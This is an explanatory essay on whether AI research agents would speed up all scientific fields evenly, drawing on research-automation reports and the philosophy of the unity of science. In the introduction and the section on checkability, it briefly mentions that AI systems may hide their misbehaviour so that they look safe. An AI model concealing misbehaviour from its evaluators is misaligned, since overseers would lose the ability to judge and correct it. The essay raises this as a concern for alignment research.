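# Would Automated Research Speed Up All Scientific Fields Evenly, Including AI Alignment?

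## What it would mean for research to speed up evenly

Research automation is the use of AI to do parts of scientific work that people have so far done themselves, such as reading the literature, writing code, running experiments and drafting papers. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the effort back to DENDRAL, a 1960s Stanford program that inferred molecular structures from chemical data. For decades afterwards, most systems each served one narrow purpose. The systems of 2026 are far more general, and the same language model can work on a proof, a model of catalysis or the training code for its own successor. This generality raises a new question of whether AI, if it makes research faster, will speed up all fields by a similar amount or speed up some greatly and others hardly at all.

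Whether research speeds up evenly matters because the order of discoveries can change their effects. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI that could help malicious people build chemical or biological weapons, and AI forecasting that could help defenders predict when and how those people would try. If the forecasting comes first, a defence is ready, but otherwise people face the danger without that defence for a time.

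The same problem exists within AI research, between work on making AI systems able to do more (capabilities research) and work on making them pursue the goals and follow the constraints that people intend (alignment research). If AI speeds up capabilities research much more than alignment research, very powerful systems could arrive before anyone knows how to keep them in check. Chan and colleagues suggest this could happen because safety is harder to measure than capability, since a system that hides its misbehaviour looks safe. They note that there is little data on whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams do. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how its own researchers use AI, OpenAI wrote that it could not assume alignment and safety would keep pace. At about the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily,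 as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

### What a research agent does

A research agent is an AI system that carries out research steps, such as reading, planning, coding, running experiments and writing, with little human help. It uses a language model that runs in a loop and has access to tools such as a search engine, a programming environment and sometimes the controls of laboratory equipment. King distinguishes agents from assistants, which support a scientist's work under close direction, and from self-driving laboratories, which choose, run and analyse physical experiments within a fixed domain. These categories can overlap, since an agent with robots attached can also be a self-driving laboratory.

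Suppose a chemist asks an agent for a cheaper catalyst. The agent searches the literature for what others have tried. It proposes hypotheses, usually more than it will pursue, and ranks them. For the best few, it plans a test and breaks the work into small tasks, such as fetching a dataset, writing a simulation and comparing the two. It writes the code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. When a result comes back, the agent checks it against the hypothesis, then refines the idea, drops it or plans another test. Eventually it drafts a paper. Larger systems divide this labour among several agents. *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Eren and Perez, 2025) describes a common arrangement in which a planner splits up the goal, executors call the tools, critics check assumptions and outputs, and a shared memory keeps track of decisions and open questions.

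Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, tested what agents would do with almost no human input. They gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents a short statement of scope, access to papers and tools, and an instruction to make real progress and not stop, but no scientific ideas. A fresh agent reviewed every result, and the agents verified their work by proof or computation where possible. Within weeks the agents had covered five areas, all in optimization theory or the physical sciences, and had written notes, drafts of whole papers and formal proofs. In a sixth area they proposed laboratory experiments, which remain untested. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the work they checked, but that was only part of the total, and they expected a full review to take months.

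People still make most of the decisions about what to study. OpenAI sorts AI research into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and found that its researchers' use of agents grew in every phase between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small share of what the agents wrote.

As of December 2026, agents have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and they do a growing share of routine research work, though with large gaps. At OpenAI in October, they completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers*, 2026). Estimated success rates also varied by type of task, with 79% for monitoring training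 runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). In biology, *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records behind 20 real laboratory decisions and asked what the lab should do next. The best agents met about 41% of the grading criteria. But when OpenAI connected its model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the company Ginkgo Bioworks, the system cut the cost of producing a protein by 40% (OpenAI, *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*, 2026).

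### Speed-up as a ratio

The speed-up of a field is how many times faster the field makes progress with AI than it would without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, define this quantity for AI research by asking how many weeks of work without AI would equal one week with it. If the answer is five weeks, the speed-up is 5. The same definition works for any field:

speed-up = (time the progress would take without AI) ÷ (time it takes with AI)

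At a speed-up of 3, a year's worth of progress takes four months. At 10 it takes about five weeks.

A ratio lets us compare fields without a common unit of progress. We can ask whether mathematics and pharmacology are each moving three times as fast as they otherwise would, even though nobody can say how many theorems are worth one drug. Research speeds up *evenly* when these ratios are similar across fields. If a slow field and a fast one both double their speed, the speed-up is even, although the fast one still moves faster in absolute terms.

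There is no sharp line between even and uneven speedups, but the extremes are easy to tell apart. With ratios of 3 and 4, most discoveries would come in roughly the same order as they would have without AI. With ratios of 10 and 1.5, two calendar years bring twenty years' worth of progress to one field and three to the other. The second field is moving 50% faster than it would have without AI, but it has fallen seventeen years' worth of progress behind the first. If the second field was supposed to make the first one safe, that gap matters more than the second field's own speedup.

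Nobody can observe the world without AI, so the usual substitute is the field's own past. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made one of the few such comparisons from outside a company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. This was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Extra computing power or staff can also push a field above its historical rate, and the ratio should exclude their effects.

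Comparison with the past can also understate a speed-up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that AI research needs more automation just to maintain its current pace. Suppose a field's remaining problems are getting harder, so that it would slow to half its old rate without AI, but agents keep it at the old rate. A chart of the field's progress would show no acceleration, even though its speed-up relative to the rate without AI would be 2.

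### Four measures that come apart

Because the ratio is so hard to observe, people tend to use adoption, success on tasks and volume of output instead. These are easier to count than real progress, but all of them can be misleading.

Adoption is the share of researchers or papers in a field that use AI. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) finds that adoption has grown exponentially in recent years in every field except mathematics and, to a lesser extent, energy research, though levels still differ between fields. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, cites estimates from September 2024 that AI-assisted writing accounted for up to 22% of published work in computer science and about 9% in mathematics. Such figures don't measure whether research has sped up, since a chemist who uses a model to polish her English counts as an adopter even though her chemistry may be no faster.

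Success on tasks, the share of assigned work that agents complete, depends heavily on what people assign. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so the doubling from 23% to 46% could reflect better models, better choices about what to delegate, or both. The success rate also depends on what counts as success. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined 18 real programming tasks and found that agents of early 2025 often wrote working code that nobody could use as it stood, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. Those agents are long out of date, but the same gap between passing a test and being useful is worth checking for in newer results.

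The volume of output, meaning the number of papers, ideas, experiments or lines of code, is growing enormously. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, but notes that running time is a poor guide to quality. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used five agent frameworks and five language models to generate 219,655 research ideas across scientific fields. The ideas clustered more tightly than human papers in the same area and stayed closer to the starting literature than later human work did. They also matched the later direction of human research less well, but this is weaker evidence against them, since an idea that people never took up might still have been good. Still, a field could get a hundred times as many ideas like these and gain far less than a hundred times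 the insight.

Real progress is what the field knows or can do that it could not before, and it is the only one of the four that enters the speed-up ratio. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that if AI made the coding part of AI research about 100 times faster, overall progress would go only about 5 times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and work out what the results meant. They acknowledge that the guess rests largely on intuition, but some gap of this kind seems hard to avoid. Progress is also slow to confirm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm really improved a model. Even careful reporting can mix measures of volume and progress. The section on outputs in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers lines of code changed, experiments run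 and a capability index, and only the index comes close to measuring progress.

An invented example shows how badly the easy measures can mislead. Take two imaginary fields a few years after agents become common:

| | Salt-marsh ecology | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who use agents | 90% | 20% |
| Delegated tasks that agents complete | 70% | 30% |
| Papers per year, relative to before | 3 times | 1.2 times |
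| Time taken by ten years' worth of progress | 8 years | 2 years |
| Speed-up | 1.25 | 5 |

The ecologists' agents clean data and draft papers very well, but the marsh still has only one growing season a year. The combinatorialists' agents fail at most of what they attempt, but a few of their successes settle questions that had held up everyone else. Ranking the two fields by the first three rows would wrongly put ecology ahead of combinatorics.

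Mathematics in 2026 looks a little like the right-hand column. It has trailed other fields on adoption, but agents have had their most striking results there. The adoption figures are older than most of those results, so mathematicians may since have caught up.

### Four views of what to expect

Two properties of a field come up repeatedly in arguments about how much AI will speed it up. The first is how much of its knowledge is tacit, meaning that practitioners use it but have not written it down or cannot fully put it into words. An example is a biologist's sense that a cell culture looks unhealthy. King lists tacit experimental understanding as one area where human scientists are still better than machines.

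The other is checkability, meaning how cheaply, quickly and reliably someone can show that a proposed result is right or wrong. A formally written proof is very easy to check because a program such as Lean can verify every step. A claim that a drug prolongs life is hard to check because the test takes years and many patients. King remarks that science has one advantage here over business or war, because nature does not try to deceive the people who study it. Alignment research may not have that advantage if the AI systems under study can hide their misbehaviour.

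There are four main views about how evenly research would speed up. One is that research is a single general skill, so an agent that mastered it would speed up every field by a similar amount. Another is that each field depends on its own unwritten knowledge, and agents will stall wherever they lack it. A third is that the largest speed-ups will go to fields where agents can find out quickly and cheaply whether they are right. The last is that a field moves only as fast as its slowest step, so its speed-up depends on what agents cannot make faster, such as a clinical trial, a growing season or a queue for computing time.

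## The debate over the unity of science

Agents are most likely to speed up every field alike if the sciences share something that an agent could learn once and use everywhere. Philosophers have debated what the sciences share for about a century, using the term "unity of science" for at least three claims. The first is that everything obeys a single set of laws, so that biology and economics are ultimately very complicated physics. The second is that all the sciences use the same method. The third is that the sciences form one linked practice, in which fields rely on each other's results whether or not they share laws or methods. Each claim could be true without the others, and they have very different consequences for research agents.

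### From Vienna to a ladder of sciences

The modern debate goes back to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who met in the 1920s and 1930s. They wanted to rid science of metaphysics, meaning claims that no observation could support or refute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Science* (2007), their manifesto called for one method and one language across the natural and social sciences. In 1928 Rudolf Carnap, a leading member, tried to show how all scientific concepts could be defined, level by level, from a few basic ones. These could come from physics or from elementary experience, depending on the purpose of the system. According to *Carnap on Unity of Science*, he then argued that the language of physics could serve as the universal language of science, and in his later work he examined several things that unity might mean. Tahko's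 *Unity of Science* quotes a 1934 statement in which Carnap combined the claims that a single language can express every empirical statement, that all states of affairs are of one kind, and that we know them all by the same method.

Otto Neurath, an economist and sociologist in the same circle, wanted something looser and had no hope of an ideal language. Dutto's *The Pyramid and the Mosaic. Otto Neurath's encyclopedism as a critical model* explains that he proposed a "universal empiricist slang" that mixed everyday and scientific words. Neurath suggested starting from ordinary speech, including its vague terms, and removing the metaphysical ones, perhaps using a list of banned words. After he fled Austria for the Netherlands in 1934, he led an international Unity of Science movement, whose main project was an encyclopedia. It was meant to let the sciences work together on problems that no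 single one could handle. To predict whether a forest fire will reach a village, for example, one needs meteorology, botany and some idea of what the villagers will do. Time magazine reported that the encyclopedia's purpose was not to impose a "super-system" on the branches of learning or to suppress honest disagreement.

Oppenheim and Putnam gave the more ambitious version of unity its clearest statement in 1958, in *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis*. They set aside unity of method as a separate matter and asked whether the laws of every science could reduce to the laws of one. In their sense, one theory reduces to a second if the second explains every observation the first does, lacks some of the first's terms, and is at least as well organised. The second theory may be more complicated if it explains enough more to justify the added complexity. A *micro-reduction* is a reduction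 to a theory about the parts of the things the first theory describes, as when a theory of cells explains what an animal does.

Oppenheim and Putnam sorted the things that science studies into six levels, so that everything above the lowest level consists of things from the level below. They then looked for micro-reductions that scientists had already achieved or at least sketched:

| Level | Things studied | An example of explanation from below |
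|---|---|---|
| 6 | Social groups | Markets, from the preferences and choices of individuals |
| 5 | Multicellular living things | Memory and learning, from networks of nerve cells (still hypothetical) |
| 4 | Cells | The copying of genes, from the structure of DNA |
| 3 | Molecules | Chemical bonds, from the behaviour of electrons |
| 2 | Atoms | Bohr's model of the atom as a system of particles |
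| 1 | Elementary particles | None, since this is the lowest level |

Micro-reductions can be chained, so if psychology reduces to the theory of nerve cells, that theory to biochemistry, and biochemistry to atomic physics, then psychology reduces to atomic physics. But Oppenheim and Putnam thought it utopian to skip a level, and "hopelessly impractical" to derive one person's behaviour directly from the particles in that person's body.

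They offered all this as a working hypothesis and did not claim to have established it. Besides the past successes, they cited evolution. If animals came from cells, it is natural to expect facts about cells to explain facts about animals. They also cited synthesis. Researchers in California had mixed protein and nucleic acid from a virus, neither of them alive, and got back active virus that could infect plants. The evidence was weakest at the highest level, human societies, where there was little established theory to reduce.

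### Fodor's argument from money

Some reductions are easy. In *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, Ruth Garrett Millikan gives the example of the cooks' rule that baking soda bubbles when you mix it with something sour. The rule follows from chemistry once we identify baking soda with sodium bicarbonate, sourness with hydrogen ions and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, argued that the special sciences, meaning all those other than fundamental physics, are mostly not like this. He began by spelling out what a reduction would take. Suppose a special science has a law that events of kind S₁ bring about events of kind S₂. To reduce it, we need two kinds of physical event, P₁ and P₂, such that:

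S₁ ↔ P₁  
S₂ ↔ P₂  
P₁ → P₂

The first two lines are *bridge laws*, each of which matches a category of the special science with a category of physics. The last line is an ordinary physical law. The law S₁ → S₂ follows from all three.

Now take Gresham's law in economics, that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and hoard the other. To reduce this law to physics we need a physical category that matches "monetary exchange". But some exchanges involve strings of wampum (shell beads), some involve dollar bills, and some involve signing a cheque. Physically these have nothing interesting in common, so the best available bridge is a list:

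monetary exchange ↔ P₁ or P₂ or P₃ or …

The list also has to cover every kind of money that people could have used but never did, because a law must hold for possible cases as well as actual ones.

Fodor then denied that such a list is a *natural kind*, roughly a category that appears in a science's laws. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and that friction causes heat. It is true, but surely not a law, that sunlight-on-plants-or-friction causes carbohydrates-or-heat. Joining two kinds with "or" therefore does not make a third kind. So the bridge from money to physics is not a law, and without bridge laws economics does not reduce to physics. Fodor thought the same probably held for psychology, since different brains, or the same brain at different times, might produce the same mental state in different ways. He added that a computer might have psychological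 states with no neurons at all. He did not regard any of this as a proof. A physical category could happen to match money, but that would be "an accident on a cosmic scale".

Fodor accepted that every monetary exchange is a physical event, and that physics can in principle explain how each one works, but he denied that the categories of economics line up with those of physics. This also let him explain why the laws of the special sciences have exceptions. If some exotic currency rotted before anyone could hoard it, Gresham's law would fail for that currency without any law of physics failing. He could also explain why the special sciences exist. He thought we would need psychology even if we could observe every neuron, because the patterns that interest psychologists cut across the physical categories, whereas on the reductionist's account we study psychology because neurons are small and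 hard to observe.

Oppenheim and Putnam had counted Gresham's law as a successful reduction, since economists derive it from the choices of individuals. Fodor's argument applies to the lower levels of reduction, from people down to particles, and doesn't affect that derivation.

### Kim's reply

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, granted that many different physical states can realise the same mental state, but argued that this damages psychology more than it damages reduction. His example was jade, which is two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite, though people once thought it was one. If every jade sample ever examined was green, and all of them turned out to be jadeite, we would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green and none about nephrite. "Jade is green", which had looked like a well-confirmed law, would turn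 out to be two claims, one of them untested. Philosophers say that jade is not *projectible*, meaning that finding a property in some samples gives no reason to expect it in the next, which might be the other mineral.

Kim then argued that pain has the same problem. Suppose one brain state realises pain in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians. Experiments on humans might show that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. If the effect depends on how human brains are wired, those experiments are no evidence about Martians. Fodor could not dismiss "human state or reptile state or Martian state" as too mixed for science and still treat pain as a good scientific category, because by his own account the two cover the same cases.

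Kim also argued that any particular pain has only the causal powers of its physical basis. If scientific kinds group together things with similar causal powers, and the physical bases of pain have different ones, then pain splits into as many kinds as it has bases. Psychology would then divide into human psychology, reptile psychology and so on, each of which could reduce to the biology of its own species, which Kim called local reduction. Millikan similarly concludes that if psychological terms name properties with many different physical bases, then the psychologies of humans, apes, Martians and robots are necessarily different sciences.

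Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, conceded much of this but thought Kim had exaggerated how different the physical bases could be. Block's "Disney Principle" holds that although teacups talk in Disney films, very few structures in the real world could support thought. Evolution, learning and deliberate design push separate systems towards similar solutions within those limits. Eyes that evolved independently resemble each other because they all have to carry light to a sensitive surface without scrambling it, and only some materials are transparent enough. So a finding about one kind of thinker may well carry over to another, even if their parts differ. Block also found it implausible that economics and computer science break up according to what money or machines are made of, as Kim's position implies.

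The dispute continues. McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, rejects Kim's conclusion outright. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, finds that Fodor's defense against Kim wavers between a claim about what we can know and a claim about what exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, some reductionists now doubt the shared premise that one mental state has many physical bases. But Kim offers little support for the single grand reduction of 1958, because he thought that local reductions were the rule even in areas where people usually assume a general one is available. He and Fodor disagree about whether a science can have general laws about things that work in physically different ways.

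### One world of laws

Other philosophers went further than Fodor and questioned whether there is one correct way to divide up the world. In his 1993 book *The Disorder of Things*, John Dupré argued that there are many equally legitimate ways of sorting things into kinds, depending on what we want to know. Botanists long placed garlic and onions in the lily family, a grouping that helps trace descent but is no use to a cook. Both the botanist's categories and the cook's pick out real similarities. Needham (2010) points out that Dupré draws mostly on biology and cookery, and that his case may not seem to carry over to chemistry, at least where chemistry is close to physics. On intermediate views, the sciences are consistent with one another but don't reduce to physics.

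Nancy Cartwright's *The Dappled World* (1999) extended the doubt to physics. It uses Neurath's example of a banknote blowing about in a windy square, where no physicist can predict where it will land. The usual explanation is that the laws of mechanics apply but the calculation is too hard. Cartwright replied that this is a matter of faith, because the evidence for those laws comes mostly from laboratories and devices that people have carefully arranged and shielded so that the laws hold. An obvious objection is that engineers keep building machines that work in new surroundings, which would be surprising if the laws did not hold there. Cartwright answered that engineers shield the machines in those surroundings too.

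Tahko reports that almost nobody now believes in the strong reductionist programme, and he defends a more modest unity. He distinguishes the unity of reality from the unity of scientific theories and explanations. His own view, natural kind monism, concerns the unity of reality. It holds that every science is ultimately about natural kinds, and that one basic notion of a natural kind covers them all, from particles to organisms. The view allows biologists to keep their own vocabulary, and it allows many different kinds at the higher levels.

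None of these philosophers was writing about research agents, so any consequences for agents are inferences from their arguments. The main one is that even a complete reduction to physics would not by itself give an agent skills it could carry from one field to another. An agent that knew all of fundamental physics could not work out from that knowledge alone why the grass in a salt marsh is dying. It could not measure the state of every particle in the marsh, or do the calculation if it had the measurements. It would also need bridge laws specifying which arrangements of particles count as a drought, a parasite or a dying plant, and people find those by doing ecology first. Block makes a related point that if we have to do psychology to discover the matching statements in physics, then deriving the psychology from them afterwards explains less than we might wish. The agent would have to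 learn what to measure in a marsh, and when, much as an ecologist does.

Shared laws would still help in smaller ways. An agent in any field can reject a proposal that violates the conservation of energy, and a program that simulates molecules is useful to both drug designers and materials scientists. This help should be greatest between neighbouring levels of the ladder, the only steps Oppenheim and Putnam thought anyone could take. If Cartwright is right, shared laws would help even less, because an agent would have to recheck each law in each new setting, and a model that worked in the laboratory would be weak evidence about the marsh.

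### One method

Fodor's argument is about the categories that sciences use, and it leaves open how scientists test claims about them. An economist who cannot define money in physical terms can still run a controlled experiment. Randomised trials of drugs and of job-training schemes both assign people to two groups by chance, treat one group, and compare the results. So the special sciences could be irreducible and still share a method. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the converse point, that a common method does not imply common theories or concepts. Someone who expects AI research agents to speed up all fields alike can therefore accept everything Fodor said, but they need a general method that does much of the research work in every field. Early programs that rediscovered scientific laws from data are relevant because they applied the same kind of search to different sciences.

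It is less clear that there is just one method. In his 1996 essay *The Disunities of the Sciences*, Ian Hacking distinguished unity as singleness, where all the sciences are fundamentally the same, from unity as harmony, where different things work well together. In particular, he doubted that there is a single scientific method. Following the historian Alistair Crombie, he recognised about half a dozen styles of reasoning that arose at different times, including mathematical proof, laboratory experiment, statistical analysis and the reconstruction of history. Most sciences use several of these. If Hacking is right, an agent would have to learn several methods, which is harder than learning one but much easier than starting over in every field. It might then do very well in fields that rely on proof and badly in those that rely on reconstructing the past.

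Fields that share a style may still require different skills. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) compares how researchers reach understanding in nine disciplines, including mathematics, chemistry, psychology and engineering. It starts from an account that de Regt developed mainly from the history of physics. On this account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, and the explanation fits the evidence and is consistent. A theory is intelligible to people who have the skills to use it. One test, meant for mathematical theories, is whether they can see roughly what the theory implies without exact calculations.

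The accounts of physics and astrophysics show how much those skills can vary even between closely related fields. Theoretical physicists look for symmetries that make a problem easier to solve, and they use diagrams to reason about processes that nobody can picture directly. Astrophysicists can't experiment on a star or wait for it to age, so they study large populations of stars at different stages and infer the life of one star from the pattern. They also run simulations, which are often so complicated that it isn't obvious which assumption produced which result. An astrophysicist understands a simulation when she can trace that connection, which some do by picturing how the system evolves and others by working through a derivation. De Regt and colleagues find that the theory describes this case well, so the standard for understanding is general. But researchers need specific skills to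 meet it, and an agent could grasp the standard without having them.

Kim's jade example also raises a problem about evidence. If research is one kind of activity, an agent's success in mathematics gives us some reason to expect success in ecology. But if "research" is like "jade", one word for several unlike things, a hundred successes in mathematics confirm only that agents are good at mathematics. This distinction matters because many of the most striking results so far come from mathematics and computing. Block's answer to Kim may apply here too. Researchers in every field have limited data, too many possible explanations and a tendency to fool themselves, and these shared problems may have led the fields to develop similar habits. Testing the same agents in very different fields would show whether success in one predicts success in another.

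### One linked practice

Neurath's encyclopedia assumed that sciences could cooperate without merging. The historian of physics Peter Galison gave the best-known account of how they do this in his 1997 book *Image and Logic*. He noticed that physics itself contains several cultures. Theorists, experimenters and instrument builders have their own training, standards and journals, and they often disagree about what the things they discuss are. Yet they work together constantly. Galison compared them to peoples who trade with each other although they speak different languages and attach different meanings to the goods. Such peoples often develop a pidgin, a simplified language good enough for trade. Galison called the places where this happens in science *trading zones*.

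One of his cases is the wartime work on radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where theoretical physicists had to work with radio engineers. The physicist Julian Schwinger could fully describe the electromagnetic fields inside a piece of equipment, but the engineers only wanted to know what signal would come out of a component for a given signal in. So he learned to present his results as simple equivalent circuits, which the engineers could use without following the theory behind them. Another case is the Monte Carlo method, which estimates an answer by simulating many random trials on a computer. It was developed in nuclear weapons research, and physicists, mathematicians, statisticians and engineers adopted it although they disagreed about what the simulations represented.

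If the sciences are one practice in this sense, a research agent can speed up a field without being good at that field's work. Suppose agents find a much faster way to simulate molecules. Drug designers benefit even if the agents are very bad at designing drugs. The links between fields should therefore spread some of the benefit from fast fields to slow ones, making the speed-ups somewhat more even than the agents' abilities would suggest. These links can also hold a fast field back when it needs a result that only a slow field can supply.

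How far progress in one field spreads to others depends on what knowledge can pass between them. Schwinger's engineers received his circuits but not his understanding of the theory. Michael Polanyi and Harry Collins, who studied tacit knowledge, would expect much knowledge to fail to transfer in any such exchange. An agent might improve the exchange, since a single language model is trained on both fields' literature and can translate between them. But Galison's pidgins developed among people who worked side by side on the same equipment and learned by trial what the others needed. It is uncertain how much of that an agent could learn from the papers they published afterwards.

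## The case that one general researcher could serve every field

Agents could speed up every field by a similar amount only if most of what researchers do relies on skills that work across fields. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon thought much of it does, and he, Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow built programs to test the idea. Their book *Scientific Discovery* (1987) treats discovery as ordinary problem solving. A scientist faces a huge number of possible laws and uses rules of thumb to decide where to look next. If the rules are general enough, a program that uses them can work on data from any science.

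### How BACON found Kepler's third law

Their best-known program, BACON, searched tables of numbers for laws. Three of its rules are enough to find the law Johannes Kepler published in 1619, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the time it takes to orbit. If two quantities rise together, BACON takes their ratio. If one rises as the other falls, it takes their product. If a quantity has the same value in every case, BACON stops and reports a law.

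Here is the route for Earth and Mars, with distance (D) in multiples of Earth's distance from the Sun and the period (P) in years:

| Quantity | Earth | Mars | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 1.524 | |
| P | 1 | 1.881 | P rises with D, so take the ratio D/P |
| D/P | 1 | 0.810 | D/P falls as D rises, so multiply them |
| D²/P | 1 | 1.235 | D²/P rises as D/P falls, so multiply them |
| D³/P² | 1 | 1.000 | The value is constant, so stop |

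The cube of the distance divided by the square of the period is the same for both planets, which is Kepler's third law. Two planets are little evidence, but Jupiter, with a distance of 5.203 and a period of 11.86, gives 1.001.

These rules don't refer to planets, so they also work on other data. The pressure of a trapped gas rises as its volume falls, so BACON multiplies the two and finds in one step that the product is constant, which is Boyle's law. Langley and colleagues called such rules weak methods, because they apply to almost any problem but use no detailed knowledge of it. A specialist's strong methods are much faster on familiar problems. But they depend on what a field already knows, and at the edge of that knowledge even specialists have to fall back on weak methods. This is a good reason to think a generalist could make discoveries, not just do routine work.

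BACON was a very limited generalist, though. It handled only numerical laws. For chemistry, the group wrote other programs, such as STAHL, which worked out what substances are made of. Like BACON, these programs worked by searching, but each had its own rules.

### One model for every field

A language model is much less limited. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) gives a modern version of Simon's view. Kohli, who leads scientific work at Google DeepMind, describes many of the hardest scientific problems as search and reasoning problems at their core, and calls AI "domain agnostic". He also argues that human experts usually train deeply in one narrow area, so hardly anyone is an expert in both genomics and high-energy physics, but an AI system can draw on both.

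Kohli's main examples support a weaker claim than that one general researcher could serve every field. His teams designed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GNoME, which predicts which materials are stable, as separate systems for separate tasks. He explains that protein folding suited AI because it had a vast space of possible answers, a clear measure of success, and a large stock of known structures from decades of laboratory work. The same approach can work in other fields that meet these conditions, but many don't. Still, AlphaFold shows that one result can be useful in many areas of research. More than three million scientists have used its database, for work on subjects ranging from malaria to honeybee survival.

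In *Building an AI Polymath*, Ho (2026) accepts that AI's successes in science are fragmented and argues for a single model trained across the natural sciences. Ho, an astrophysicist, founded a research collaboration that is trying to build one. She thinks reading the literature isn't enough, because language models lack a grounded understanding of the physical world, so her model would also learn from the raw output of telescopes, medical scanners and other instruments. She expects knowledge from one field to help in others because fields share deep structure, such as the conservation of energy.

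Ho also describes a way to check this by comparing two models trained with the same total amount of computing. One is trained only on data from field B, and the other on field A first and then on field B. If the second model does better at B, it learned something useful from A. In early tests, training on simulations of oceans or biological fluids improved a model's performance in aerodynamics or astrophysics. Knowledge did transfer between disciplines, but all of these problems are about how fluids move, so their mathematics is closely related. Ho acknowledges that a general scientific model doesn't exist yet, and that nobody has a rigorous measure of how much knowledge passes from one discipline to another.

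The spread of generative AI offers some indirect support. *This Time Is Different* (2026), by Kevin Boudreau and co-authors, traces three waves of AI (deep learning, natural language processing and generative AI) through 4.8 million academic papers from 1950 to 2024. Generative AI spread faster than the earlier two and much more evenly across fields. The paper's explanation is that deep learning required specialist skills or a collaborator from computer science, whereas almost anyone can use a chatbot straight away. Teams that used generative AI were also smaller than teams that used the older methods, perhaps because the model replaced some of the expertise a co-author would have brought.

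We should expect this pattern if one tool is useful everywhere. But adoption is a poor guide to progress, so it doesn't establish Boudreau and co-authors' suggestion that the benefits are also spreading more evenly.

### The same integral in physics and biology

Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, has put the generalist view into practice. In *Vibe physics* (March 2026), he described how he and Anthropic's model Claude wrote a physics paper in two weeks instead of the usual year. The paper took more than 110 drafts, and Claude was sloppy enough that Schwartz needed his own expertise to judge whether its work was accurate.

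By October, Schwartz had stopped trying to make Claude work like a physicist. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes his search for problems that suit current models instead. Sina's Chinese-language account, *哈佛物理教授用Claude三个月横扫18个领域36个难题后，他总结出了一套可复现的AI科研框架* (2026), explains that a problem is "Claude-shaped" when one field is stuck on it but mathematics, physics or computer science has had a solution for years that nobody in the stuck field knows about. In three months, Schwartz and 19 collaborators went through about 400 candidate problems and finished 36 manuscripts in 18 fields, including ecology, economics and linguistics.

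*BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026) describes the design of the toolkit this work relied on, a collection of programs for exact calculation that a language model can run, combine and extend. It began with Feynman integrals, which physicists need to predict what happens when particles collide. Using the toolkit, Claude found exact formulas for thirty of these integrals, fifteen of which Schwartz could not find in the literature. The programs also worked on a problem in statistics.

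Suppose a coin lands heads eight times in ten tosses. Is it biased? If the coin is fair, the probability of that exact sequence is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. If it is biased by some unknown amount, with probability x of heads, the sequence has probability x⁸(1 − x)². We don't know x, so we average over every value from 0 to 1:

∫ x⁸(1 − x)² dx = (8! × 2!) ÷ 11! = 1/495

This average is the *evidence* for the biased-coin hypothesis. It is about 2.1 times the figure for a fair coin, so someone who began with even odds should now put the probability that the coin is biased at about two-thirds.

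The expression inside the integral is a product of simple polynomials, x and 1 − x, each raised to the number of times that outcome occurred. More complicated models of counted data have the same form, with longer polynomials and more unknowns. Feynman integrals also have this form after a standard change of variables. Physicists rarely calculate each of these integrals from scratch, because they can use known relations to derive one from another. The coin's integrals are related too. After k heads in n tosses, one more head multiplies the evidence by (k + 1)/(n + 2), so a ninth head takes it from 1/495 to 1/660 without calculating a new integral.

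Biologists need integrals of this kind to decide which family tree best explains the DNA of several species. For about thirty years they have estimated these integrals by Monte Carlo simulation, which leaves random error. Schwartz's toolkit computes the evidence as an exact fraction for trees of four or five species under simple models of mutation. One of the programs it uses for this was written for Feynman integrals and needed no changes. The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of species, so the exact method can't yet replace simulation for large trees.

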